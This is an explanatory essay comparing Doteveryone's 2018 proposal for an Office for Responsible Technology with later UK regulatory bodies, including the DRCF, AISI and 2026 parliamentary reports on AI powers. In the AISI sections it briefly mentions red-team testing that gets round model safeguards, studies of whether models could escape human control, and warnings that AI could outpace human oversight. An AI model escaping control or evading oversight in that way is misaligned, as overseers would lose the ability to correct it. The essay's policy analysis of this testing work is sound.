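# Doteveryone's proposals for regulating technology, compared with later UK AI and online safety policy

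## What did Doteveryone propose, and why?

Doteveryone was a British think tank that worked from 2015 to 2020 on what it called responsible technology, meaning digital products and services whose makers consider their effects on society as well as on the individual customer. In October 2018 it proposed that the UK set up an independent public body, the Office for Responsible Technology, to strengthen existing regulators, gather evidence and consult the public, and help people obtain redress (having a complaint heard and a wrong put right). No government created a body of that name, but the UK has since built institutions that do some of this work in online safety and artificial intelligence. It is much harder to determine whether Doteveryone influenced these institutions than how closely they resemble its proposal.

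### A five-year think tank

Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, described Doteveryone in the BBC's Dimbleby Lecture of March 2015, before it existed. She founded and chaired it, and Rachel Coldicutt was its founding chief executive. Its staff built things as well as writing papers. *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone* (2020), its farewell report, lists a prototype complaints service and a mock gig-work platform. It also describes a 2017 attempt at a Fairtrade-style mark for technology, which the staff dropped because software keeps changing after people buy it.

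On 28 May 2020 Doteveryone announced that it was closing. It said the debate it had wanted to start was now mainstream and many other organisations had joined in. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, took over its research. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes trustworthy uses of data, took over its practical tools, chiefly a set of methods that help product teams think through unintended consequences. In its farewell report, Doteveryone said it had helped shape technology regulation, especially on online harms, but this is its own assessment and needs outside support. Doteveryone closed before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, so anyone who still wanted the Office had to argue for it elsewhere. Coldicutt stayed in the field, and a UK Parliament transcript records her giving a Lords committee evidence on how regulators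 coordinate, by then as research director of another organisation, Careful Industries.

### Who regulated technology in 2018

In 2018 the UK had no regulator for the internet, but the work of many regulators touched on it. In its 2019 report, *Regulating in a digital world*, a House of Lords committee counted over a dozen of them and complained of both overlaps and gaps.

- Ofcom regulates communications, including broadcasters and telecoms companies. Its online role in 2018 was small and mostly concerned television-like content. It has since become the online safety regulator too.
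- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law against companies and public bodies alike. In May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation raised its maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of an organisation's global turnover.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) oversees competition and consumer markets. It examines mergers, and it can open a study of any market that worries it.
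- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms. It also runs a "sandbox", in which firms try new products on real customers under its supervision.

*Regulating for Responsible Technology* (Ohrvik-Stott and Miller, 2018), a green paper (a document that invites comment), gave examples of what these bodies missed. Advertising that targets people using their personal data fell between the remits of the ICO and the advertising industry's own watchdog, and neither was looking at it directly. The CMA had long judged markets largely by prices, a measure of little use for services that people get free in exchange for their data. The Electoral Commission reported on campaign finance weeks after the vote. Even the ICO, the strongest of the group on digital matters, was short of technical staff. Christopher Wylie, who exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of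 Facebook data, told MPs that the ICO had asked him questions that no database engineer would have needed to ask.

Social media posts were the clearest gap in regulation. The Lords committee noted that no regulator was responsible for what users published. Ofcom's chief executive, Sharon White, had also pointed this out, but Ofcom could not widen its remit without Parliament.

### From an internet regulator to an office for regulators

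In the green paper, dated 25 May 2018, Ohrvik-Stott and Miller argued for a new, independent internet regulator. It would audit how companies design their technology, assess a product's likely effects before it spread, set standards, and act as an ombudsman of last resort for complaints. They drew tools from other fields. William Perrin, a former civil servant with experience of setting up regulators, had suggested a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. The idea of a stop notice came from environmental law. On preliminary evidence of harm, a company might have to halt an algorithm until someone had tested it for bias.

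By October Doteveryone had changed its mind. Jacob Ohrvik-Stott explained why in a launch post, *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology*. After 48 interviews with regulators, lawyers, technologists, consumer advocates, academics and others, as well as workshops and public consultations, the team concluded that a single "command-and-control" regulator for the internet could not work, because every regulator was now dealing with digital technology in its own sector.

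The argument is roughly that an internet regulator needs a boundary between internet matters and everything else, and that this boundary disappears once lenders, hospitals and carmakers all depend on software. A new regulator would then either take over much of other regulators' work or leave most problems with sector regulators who still lacked the skills to handle them. Doteveryone's *The Office for Responsible Technology* quotes a comment by Richard Pope, who contributed to Doteveryone's work, that such a body "would end up being the regulator of everything". Ohrvik-Stott added in the same post that the UK had some 90 regulators and that it was unreasonable to expect each to hire technical staff of the standard that industry could afford, so sharing expertise made more sense.

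The change was smaller than it sounds. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller had already conceded in May that no single regulator could secure accountability alone, and most of the jobs they listed then reappear in October: building regulators' skills, looking ahead, consulting the public, and giving people somewhere to complain. The October version mostly dropped routine authority over how companies design their products. This was a real loss, because a regulator with its own enforcement powers can act when it sees a problem, whereas an office that advises other regulators depends on them to act, or on Parliament to give them the power. The interviews are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they included regulators, who had an obvious interest in a body that would help them over one that might take their work. The regulators may still have been right, since the argument about boundaries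 does not depend on who made it.

### The Office on paper

In the full October report, Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt proposed three functions for the Office. It would strengthen existing regulators by reviewing their powers, lending them expertise and leading horizon scanning (organised work to spot new technologies and their risks before they become widespread). It would inform policymakers and the public by commissioning research, publishing guidance and consulting people on the values that should guide regulation. It would also support people seeking redress by setting standards for how companies handle complaints and mediating disputes that companies failed to settle.

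Doteveryone proposed that the Office advise other regulators and, in a narrower field, regulate companies itself. The Office could review a regulator's remit and recommend changes to Parliament, but it could not order the regulator to do anything. Doteveryone's usual description of the Office as sitting above the other regulators therefore suggests more authority than the plan gave it. The Office would have stronger powers over companies, which would have to hand over information for research and could face sanctions for persistently bad complaints handling.

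Independence mattered to Doteveryone for two reasons, both already in the green paper. First, government also uses technology, for data sharing and automated decisions about public services, and should face the same scrutiny as a company. Second, governments tend not to think beyond the next election, as Jack Stilgoe of University College London told Ohrvik-Stott and Miller, while a technology's effects can take much longer to appear.

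Doteveryone wanted ministers to expand the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body that the government was then setting up, until it could take on all of the Office's responsibilities. Ohrvik-Stott said this would take a radical rethink of the Centre's remit and ambition. As an advisory body inside government, the Centre would also have needed more independence from ministers, which Doteveryone thought essential.

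Doteveryone estimated that the Office would cost about £37 million a year to run, based on the costs of comparable bodies. This was more than twice the budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law across the whole economy. Computer Weekly later reported that the Commission's budget had stayed frozen at £17.1 million. Ohrvik-Stott also wrote that public trust and responsible innovation would repay the money a hundred times over, though this seems to express enthusiasm rather than a calculated return.

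The proposed body's obvious weakness was its breadth. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, warned in its commentary on the October report, *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, that a body covering all digital technology, from personal data to transport to employment, might lack focus, disappoint expectations and end up with conflicting aims. It saw a great deal of merit in a central body that developed policy and helped regulators. But it doubted that the same body should handle complaints, because their success usually depends more on the law of each sector than on the technology involved. Doteveryone had rejected a single internet regulator for trying to cover everything, and critics could make much the same objection to its own proposal. Doteveryone could reply that advising on everything is easier than regulating everything, but that applies better to the first two functions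 than to mediation, which requires understanding each case.

### What the surveys can support

Doteveryone rested its case for change partly on public opinion, which it measured twice under the title *People, Power and Technology*.

For Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* (2018), the research firm BritainThinks surveyed 2,038 people online in December 2017 and another 500 by telephone. The telephone respondents went online once a week at most, so an online questionnaire would have missed them. BritainThinks weighted the results by age, gender and region, and the BBC paid for the work. Half the respondents said the internet had made life a lot better for people like them, but only 12% saw a very positive effect on society. Some 43% saw no point in reading terms and conditions because companies would do what they wanted anyway. The responses were collected before the Cambridge Analytica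 scandal broke in March 2018, so the scandal cannot explain them.

Miller, Kitcher and colleagues (2020), in *People, Power and Technology*, repeated the exercise with more than 2,000 people between 25 February and 1 March 2020, online only. They then held eight focus groups by video call, with 30 participants, just after the first Covid lockdown began. The funders included the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the CDEI, the Scottish Government and the accountancy firm PwC. Two of these had a stake in the results, since the department was responsible for digital policy and Doteveryone wanted to enlarge the CDEI. Doteveryone said that funders had no influence on its positions, and it published the data for others to check.

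In Doteveryone's 2020 survey, 67% of respondents said that people like them had no say in what technology companies do, and only 19% believed that the companies designed products with users' best interests in mind. Half saw attempts to cheat or harm them as a normal part of being online. While 58% said the technology sector was regulated too little, 2% said it was regulated too much. Heavier regulation was preferred by 64% even if it meant fewer services to choose from, while 36% preferred the opposite.

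The 2020 sample left out people who are not online, who may well feel they have the least power. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford Internet Survey 2019 Sample Methodology and Weighting* (2019) describes a stricter method, which draws addresses at random from the postal file and then picks a person at random from each household. Still, sampling error could not plausibly account for the discontent shown by a split of 58% to 2%. Small changes between the two surveys deserve more caution because the method changed.

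The larger difficulty is that public discontent does not show which institution is needed. In the 2018 survey, 60% wanted an independent body to help enforce fair treatment by online services, but 66% wanted government to do it and 61% the companies themselves, so respondents could evidently choose several answers. Doteveryone cited the survey in May 2018 to support a single internet regulator, then in October to support an Office that would not be one. The survey therefore cannot decide between the two designs. The Lords committee made a similar leap when it quoted Doteveryone on people's sense of disempowerment and inferred in its report that "independent oversight is required". That may be true, but the survey shows only that people felt powerless. The choice of institution has to rest on other evidence, such as the record of existing regulators and the argument about boundaries.

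### AI as one technology among several

AI was never the main subject of these proposals. In 2018 Doteveryone listed it alongside internet-connected devices, distributed ledgers (the technology behind cryptocurrencies) and the data economy. In the 2020 survey, 58% of respondents worried about decisions made by AI, while 83% worried about scams. Doteveryone mostly had in mind AI that made decisions within an existing sector. One example in the October report, which Open Rights Group quotes, is a mortgage customer who suspects that an algorithm is charging them more because of their race.

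Doteveryone closed before the arrival of today's general-purpose models, single systems that can draft a contract, write software and discuss a medical symptom. These models fit its reasoning in one respect, since they are used in every regulator's sector at once. But a sector regulator can examine how a lender uses such a model without being able to examine the model itself, and the 2018 plan offered little on who should test a system before anyone uses it for a particular purpose.

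## Did the UK create a central body to strengthen its regulators?

The UK has created several bodies that do part of this job, but none has the full remit Doteveryone proposed. Four large regulators coordinate their digital work voluntarily, and central government has run some AI support for regulators since 2023. Parliamentary committees have asked for something stronger at least three times, in 2019, 2021 and 2026.

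### What the Office would have done for regulators

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, had found that regulators differed in how free they were to point out gaps in their remits. Some of those Doteveryone interviewed worried that asking for new powers would overstep their role. Doteveryone's proposed Office would therefore ask on their behalf. It would review regulators' resources and governance as well as their remits, and could recommend that Parliament create new bodies where no existing one fitted. Government already ran similar reviews to cut costs to business, and Doteveryone wanted to use the same methods, such as impact assessments and market studies, for social ends.

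The Office would also keep a pool of specialists in subjects that come up in every sector, such as cyber security and algorithm testing. The ICO had begun to hire more technical staff by late 2018, but only after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a surge of work under new data protection law and repeated public appeals from the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham. Smaller regulators were unlikely to have a scandal of that size to help them recruit. Secondments would bring company leaders, ethicists and academics into regulators and send regulators' staff to spend time with them. Doteveryone thought that the FCA and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority already did horizon scanning well, and the Office would help other regulators set up their own foresight teams.

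Later research supports much of this diagnosis. *Regulatory capacity capture* (Neudert, 2023), a study of how the Online Safety Act came about, drew on 33 interviews in 2021 with people from government, industry and civil society. It found that government lacked the basic resources to regulate platforms (information, money, legal authority and organised expertise), that the platforms had more of them, and that this imbalance gave companies a way to shape the rules. The Office would have supplied expertise and some information, but it could only have recommended that others provide the money and authority. The finding also points to a risk in Doteveryone's secondments, since someone on loan from a technology company may bring the company's view of a problem along with technical knowledge.

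### The Lords' Digital Authority

The best documentary evidence that Doteveryone influenced policy on this function is the House of Lords Communications Committee's March 2019 report, *Regulating in a digital world*. The committee describes the Office in one paragraph, which lists its three functions and cites Doteveryone's October report in a footnote. Two paragraphs later, the committee recommends a new body of its own, the Digital Authority.

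The Digital Authority would look for gaps in regulation and recommend powers to fill them, keep a centre of expertise on digital trends, lend expert investigators to regulators and survey the public. These tasks cover most of the Office's first two functions, though the committee left out redress. The committee also proposed letting the Digital Authority instruct regulators to deal with specific problems, a power that Doteveryone had not suggested. The Authority would report to a Cabinet Office minister and, every quarter, to Parliament. Its board would include the chief executives of the regulators concerned, which is awkward because they would help run the body that instructed them.

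The committee had clearly read Doteveryone's proposal and thought it relevant to its own, but it did not credit Doteveryone with the idea. Earlier in the same passage, it described Denham's suggestion for a body that would do horizon scanning and help coordinate regulators. An Ofcom director also told the committee that an overarching body had "real attractions". Doteveryone was therefore one of at least two sources, and the committee's report does not show how much it drew on Doteveryone rather than Denham. Any influence was on a recommendation that ministers were free to decline.

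The government did not set up the Digital Authority. Margot James, then the digital minister, had told the committee that her department already had a team watching emerging technologies. The government's Plan for Digital Regulation, published in July 2021, presented a different body as an important step towards coherence.

### Four regulators and a voluntary forum

That body was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom formed in July 2020. The FCA joined in April 2021. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee returned to its earlier proposals in *Digital regulation* (2021), it reported that the DRCF had no basis in statute and could not direct its members. The four regulators employed its staff, because it had no employment structure of its own. Each regulator remained separately accountable for joint decisions, and no one answered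 to Parliament for the forum as a whole.

The members had already worked together. The ICO and Ofcom had cooperated on checking users' ages, and the CMA and the ICO had published a statement on how competition and data protection fit together. They had also started to map their shared concerns about algorithms. Kate Davies of Ofcom told the committee that regulators now discussed new rules while planning them, instead of trying to coordinate them once they were finished. This is a useful change, and a voluntary group may well have brought it about sooner than a new authority could have, although the evidence for it came mostly from the regulators themselves.

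Horizon scanning proved harder. The regulators could not match technology companies' salaries, a difficulty Doteveryone had hoped to ease with a shared pool of experts. Will Hayter of the CMA warned that each regulator could easily put ten people onto a single new technology, which would waste scarce staff. Other witnesses doubted that the country needed more scanning. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), said that reports on digital regulation came out almost daily and that even a specialist could not keep up. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation that had worked on online safety, complained that all this activity had produced little regulation. Doteveryone had wanted regulators to have better foresight, wider powers and more technical skill. If these witnesses were right, by 2021 the country had enough forecasts but too few people with the authority to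 act on them.

Doteveryone had designed the Office to serve some 90 regulators, but the DRCF had four members. A research group at the LSE objected that this small membership concentrated power in the "big four" and shut out others with relevant knowledge, including the Gambling Commission, the Advertising Standards Authority and the CDEI. Murray noted that the forum planned work on children's rights although the Children's Commissioner was not a member. Davies replied that expanding too quickly would make it harder to get things done, and that the forum had begun holding round tables with other regulators. Her reply was reasonable for a body little more than a year old, but it offered little help to small regulators that needed support with algorithms.

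The forum's lack of authority mattered most where its members disagreed. Encryption, for example, protects users' privacy, which is the ICO's concern, but it can also hide child abuse, which was about to become Ofcom's concern. Elena Abrusci, an academic who gave written evidence, pointed out that the forum had no independent chair and no procedure for settling such conflicts.

The DRCF told the committee that it could deliver some of a Digital Authority's benefits without adding another body that would need coordinating and would compete for the same few experts. Its members had an obvious interest in avoiding an overseer, but their point about experts was a good one, and the committee conceded that the skills shortage might make its original plan unachievable in the short term. The committee instead proposed that Parliament turn the DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board, with an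 independent chair, more members, legal duties to cooperate and the power to settle conflicts by directing its members. Chris Philp, then the technology minister, had told the committee that the voluntary forum was right for the time being, partly because the regulators had been able to set it up faster than a statutory body.

| Body | Which regulators | Power over them | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
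| Office for Responsible Technology (proposed 2018) | All, some 90 | Reviews them and recommends changes | Independent, with recommendations to Parliament |
| Digital Authority (proposed 2019) | Those with a role in the digital world | Can instruct them | A Cabinet Office minister and Parliament |
| DRCF (created 2020) | Four members | None | Each member answers for itself |
| Digital Regulation Board (proposed 2021) | The DRCF's members and other statutory regulators | Can direct them to settle conflicts | Parliament, through an independent chair |

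The UK did not create a Digital Regulation Board, but Parliament adopted a small part of the idea in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act requires the CMA to consult other regulators, including the other three DRCF members, before using its new powers over the largest technology firms in ways that could hamper those regulators' work. In April 2024 the DRCF also opened an advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, as a one-year pilot with about £2 million of government money. Innovators whose questions crossed several remits could get one informal answer from all four regulators. The service was for companies, whereas Doteveryone had wanted a hub to help regulators deal with them.

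By autumn 2026, a new Information Commission had replaced the ICO, one of the founding members, according to Privacy Laws & Business's *UK Report November 2026*.

### AI and the central functions

In March 2023 the government chose to rely on existing regulators for AI too, in a white paper (a formal statement of policy) titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Regulators would apply these within their own sectors, at first without any new legal duty to do so. Ministers argued that rigid legislation could hold back innovation, and that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and clash with regulators who already knew their fields. Doteveryone had rejected a single internet regulator for much the same reasons.

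Ministers also accepted that regulators would need help, and promised central functions to support them. Government would monitor how well the framework worked, assess AI risks across the economy, watch for new developments, look for gaps between regulators, support sandboxes, inform businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries'. Most of these functions resembled those in Doteveryone's plan for the Office. The big difference is that ministers kept them in government, at least at first, while Doteveryone had wanted a body that could criticise ministers.

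The similarity is weak evidence that Doteveryone influenced ministers. Doteveryone had closed almost three years earlier, and by 2023 the Lords committee, several of its witnesses and the regulators had argued for pooled expertise and better coordination, so ministers could easily have found the idea elsewhere.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had inherited Doteveryone's research, published its reply, *Regulating AI in the UK*, in July 2023. It pointed out that existing regulators did not cover the whole economy. Recruitment, for example, had no regulator of its own, and oversight of policing and other public services was patchy, so no one was responsible for applying the five principles in those areas. The institute also wanted regulators to have far more money and a legal duty to take account of the principles.

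The objection about coverage is harder to meet, because training cannot help where no regulator exists. Doteveryone had at least planned for this problem, since the Office could have told Parliament publicly that a new body was needed. Under the white paper, officials looking for gaps would report to the ministers who had just decided against creating a new regulator.

In February 2024, the government announced £10 million to help regulators build AI skills and tools. Split equally among 90 regulators, that would be about £110,000 each, enough for perhaps one or two specialists for a year. Doteveryone had estimated that the Office would cost £37 million a year to run. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient.

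By then some of the central functions existed. A team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy, was assessing risks and working with regulators. DSIT had issued initial guidance on the five principles and asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The DRCF's hub was advising innovators. The government was still planning how to evaluate the whole framework and had put off the legal duty.

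### What became of the CDEI

Doteveryone had hoped that the CDEI would grow into the Office, but the government never carried out its plan to give the CDEI a basis in statute. The CDEI's advisory board ended in September 2023, and in February 2024 the government renamed what remained the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team within DSIT. The unit helped organisations adopt data-driven technology in ways that people could trust. Although its name resembled that of Doteveryone's proposed Office, it had no role in reviewing regulators' powers.

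The Regulatory Innovation Office, a newer body, looks more like Doteveryone's proposed Office in its formal position. The Labour government elected in July 2024 set it up that October, also within DSIT. It works across many regulators, looks for rules that have fallen behind technology and presses for changes to them. Its first priorities were engineering biology, space, AI in healthcare, and drones and other autonomous vehicles. It also took over the work of the Regulatory Horizons Council, which had advised ministers since 2019 on how regulation should respond to new technology.

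However, the Regulatory Innovation Office aims to bring products to market sooner by cutting delay and red tape. Doteveryone had wanted to use the methods of deregulation to tackle social harm, but the office has largely kept them for their original purpose. Faster approval can also serve the public, for instance when a useful medical device reaches patients sooner. But an office that ministers judge by speed will give less help to a regulator that lacks the power to stop a harmful product.

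### The centre reorganised again

In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a government fact sheet, lists where its work went. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation to the business department. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would drive overall strategy. The fact sheet does not cover who would now support regulators on AI.

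Critics thought the change would make coordination harder. Heloise Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and digital government, and that three departments with wider briefs would now have to work out who did what. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs on the Commons science committee were still asking three secretaries of state where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). But the change could also help coordination. The minister for AI now attends Cabinet, and the Lords committee had wanted its Digital Authority to report to the Cabinet Office because that department can work across the others. Whether regulators benefit depends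 on whether anyone there has the job of helping them.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, thought that reorganisation would not be enough. It opened an inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, when the DRCF had existed for six years, the committee concluded that many regulators dealt with some of AI's harms but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI".

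In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called instead for an AI Bill that would sort systems by risk, ban some uses and require advance approval for others that posed a high risk to human rights. It also wanted a single independent statutory body to monitor harms, receive people's concerns, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The Office would also have monitored harms, but this body would have much stronger powers over companies. It is closer to the regulator that Doteveryone proposed in May 2018 and had dropped by October.

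Doteveryone gave it up because digital technology runs through every regulator's sector, and that reason applies to AI too. The committee's best answer is that AI developers escape much of today's regulation. Most existing law applies when someone puts an AI system to use, so responsibility falls more on the user than on the designer, and regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it. The companies that develop the underlying models are far fewer and easier to identify than the users of AI, so a regulator for developers could have a fairly clear remit, and sector regulators could go on dealing with users. But the committee also proposed duties at every stage from design to use, so Parliament would still have to decide which regulator leads when a bank or a police force misuses a system.

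The government replied on 20 November, six days after its two-month deadline. It stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, as reported in Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This was still essentially the position of the 2023 white paper, although a different party was now in power.

Burnham gave the fullest account of current policy on 30 November, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also said that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails the compact would include: human control over AI, openness from developers about risks and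 incidents, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and the use of AI for public benefit.

When asked about a domestic AI Bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter reported that he hoped for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards sooner. He saw some scope for extra requirements under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament, but acknowledged that it would not deal with AI's wider problems. The government has set no timetable for an AI Bill.

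A Cabinet committee can settle arguments between departments, but it has no staff of technical experts to lend to regulators. Recent funding has also mostly gone to purposes other than supporting regulators. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

There is a sensible case for agreeing rules for developers internationally, since the leading companies work across borders and could otherwise face conflicting demands. But that is a much weaker reason to delay help for domestic regulators. The UK could decide now who helps the Equality and Human Rights Commission examine a recruitment algorithm, which no G20 agreement will settle.

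## Who gathers evidence on AI, and does the public have a say?

The UK has built an internationally respected institute to test advanced AI models, but has given it no legal right to access them. Regulators, academics, charities and parliamentary committees produce evidence about AI's everyday effects, but no independent body is responsible for bringing it together. Ministers regularly survey the public about AI, but it is rarely possible to trace a policy to what people said.

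### The evidence Doteveryone wanted

In October 2018 Doteveryone complained that policymakers had so little evidence about online harm that they were working from "anecdote and outrage". Its proposed Office would first collect what academics, charities and existing networks already knew, then pay for research to fill the gaps. It would commission outsiders where they had better skills, for example to study vulnerable people. It would also check whether remedies such as attempts to "inoculate" people against misinformation worked.

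Companies held much of the information this research would need, so Doteveryone wanted a legal power to compel the owners of digital technology to supply it, in confidence where it included trade secrets. To show how little evidence there was, Doteveryone quoted Claire Lilley of Google, who had told MPs that month that lawmaking needed solid evidence and that it "just isn't there at the moment". She may well have been right, but the argument also suited Google, and the fact that its own records could have helped to fill the gap is a good reason for wanting such a power.

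The Office would also have advised the public, warning people quickly about large data breaches and running longer campaigns on things they understood poorly, such as how free services make their money. In Doteveryone's 2018 survey, 92% of respondents wanted one place to learn about their rights online, but only 28% knew where to look. Today Ofcom has a legal duty to promote media literacy, the data protection regulator explains data rights, and the National Cyber Security Centre warns about attacks. People therefore have to know which body handles their problem before they can get advice. Doteveryone did not expect guidance to solve every problem, because it estimated that the average person would need 250 hours a year to read all the terms and conditions they met online.

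Finally, the Office would have consulted the public continuously about the values behind regulation. People might have discussed how to weigh free speech against freedom from abuse, or how far to automate care work. Regulators, funders and software developers would then have applied the resulting principles. Doteveryone quoted one reader, Tom Saunders, who wanted to go further and have a regular dialogue between the public and regulators about the detail of regulation, but it did not take up his suggestion.

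### What the AI Security Institute does

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce started that year with £100 million, nearly three times Doteveryone's estimate of the whole Office's annual cost. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a briefing by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

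AISI's staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer system. They also try to get round the model's safeguards, and study whether it could escape human control. By October 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to the Commons by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. They were evaluating the latest models at the time, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Budget's £500 million was for more than testing, so it does not show how much AISI will receive.

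AISI's remit now largely excludes cases like Doteveryone's mortgage customer, who suspected an algorithm of racial bias. The institute focuses mainly on severe risks from the most capable models, though it does some research on social effects. In December 2025 it reported that about a third of the UK adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had to gather its own evidence on discrimination, privacy and people's lack of an effective remedy.

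There is a good argument for the narrow remit, because few people can do this kind of testing. A body that also had to study mortgages, recruitment and screen time might have done all of it badly, which was roughly Open Rights Group's worry about the Office. The severe risks have also become much harder to dismiss since 2018. Breese (2026), in the openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already causes. The UK can gather evidence on both, because different people can collect it, but it has funded research on catastrophic risks on a scale that it has not matched for existing harms.

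AISI also differs from the Office in how it obtains information. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, often before release. In 2024 a Commons committee welcomed the institute's progress in recruiting but worried about gaps in its powers to test models and about how little it had said about its results. Two years later its access was still insecure, because the law did not guarantee it. Narayan told MPs in his October statement that the government had spent recent weeks in talks with the labs and the US government to "retain" this access, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland.

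Voluntary access has advantages. Engineers may speak more freely to a research partner than to an authority that can fine their employer, and AISI began work far sooner than if it had waited for an Act of Parliament. But a company can stop cooperating when AISI's findings become awkward, which is when the public most needs them.

AISI writes mainly for ministers, though also for other researchers. On 29 November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter about companies using AI to build their next models. AISI was highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud at the next day's Liaison Committee hearing (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He published the letter and told MPs that AISI's advice had helped to prompt his proposals for global guardrails.

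This expert advice reached the top of government very quickly, and Doteveryone's proposed Office might never have had such access. An adviser inside the Cabinet Office can get a Prime Minister's attention in a day, but is in a weaker position to criticise the Prime Minister publicly, which is why Doteveryone wanted the Office to be independent. The letter also gives ordinary readers reason to worry but little to act on, whereas the Office would have had a duty to explain risks to the people who faced them.

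### The 2026 dispute over powers

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up AISI's lack of powers in autumn 2026. On 13 October it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how they worked with AISI.

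The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), on 18 November. It praised AISI's work as invaluable but stressed that AISI "is not a regulator". It wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

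The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework. Several concern evidence: the state has no legal power to access models, no one has to verify developers' safety claims independently, and developers do not have to report incidents or prove a model is safe before releasing it. Others concern how the government can act on the evidence. Most importantly, it has no power to restrict or halt a model's use. The committee wants a statutory regulator, separate from AISI, to fill such gaps.

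Doteveryone would have let one body both do research and compel companies to supply information. Separating the two jobs protects the frank relationship between AISI's scientists and the labs, and means the people who measure a risk do not have to defend decisions about it. But the regulator would then need enough experts of its own to know what to ask for, which would again divide the UK's small pool of specialists. Without them, it would depend on AISI for every judgement.

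A bigger difficulty, which the committee acknowledged, is that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament can set conditions for firms that want to do business in the UK, but it cannot easily make a foreign laboratory give outsiders access. Even a willing company may limit what they see. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Burnham at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

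The government had already acted in part by the time the committee reported. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 19 October, ministers tabled an AI amendment to it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to stop them recurring. Narayan had told MPs a week earlier that he was considering how to identify and report near misses, and how the Bill might deal with the risk of losing control of AI.

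The new clause may reach much further than that suggests. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for UnHerd, read it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order the companies to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the law as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company or data centre used its model. Even on this reading, the clause covers a limited subject. It could apply to a laboratory in California because an energy company used its model, and still do nothing for someone turned down by a recruitment algorithm. Much depends on secondary legislation, which ministers have still to draft after consulting industry.

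Smith objected that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps a single day for real scrutiny. This is a serious complaint about such a broad power, whether or not the power is a good idea. She also feared that regulation would slow British access to models that the country needs for cyber defence. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Delay is therefore a real drawback, though a fairly small one so far. The figures predate the clause, so they cannot show how much more delay it would cause.

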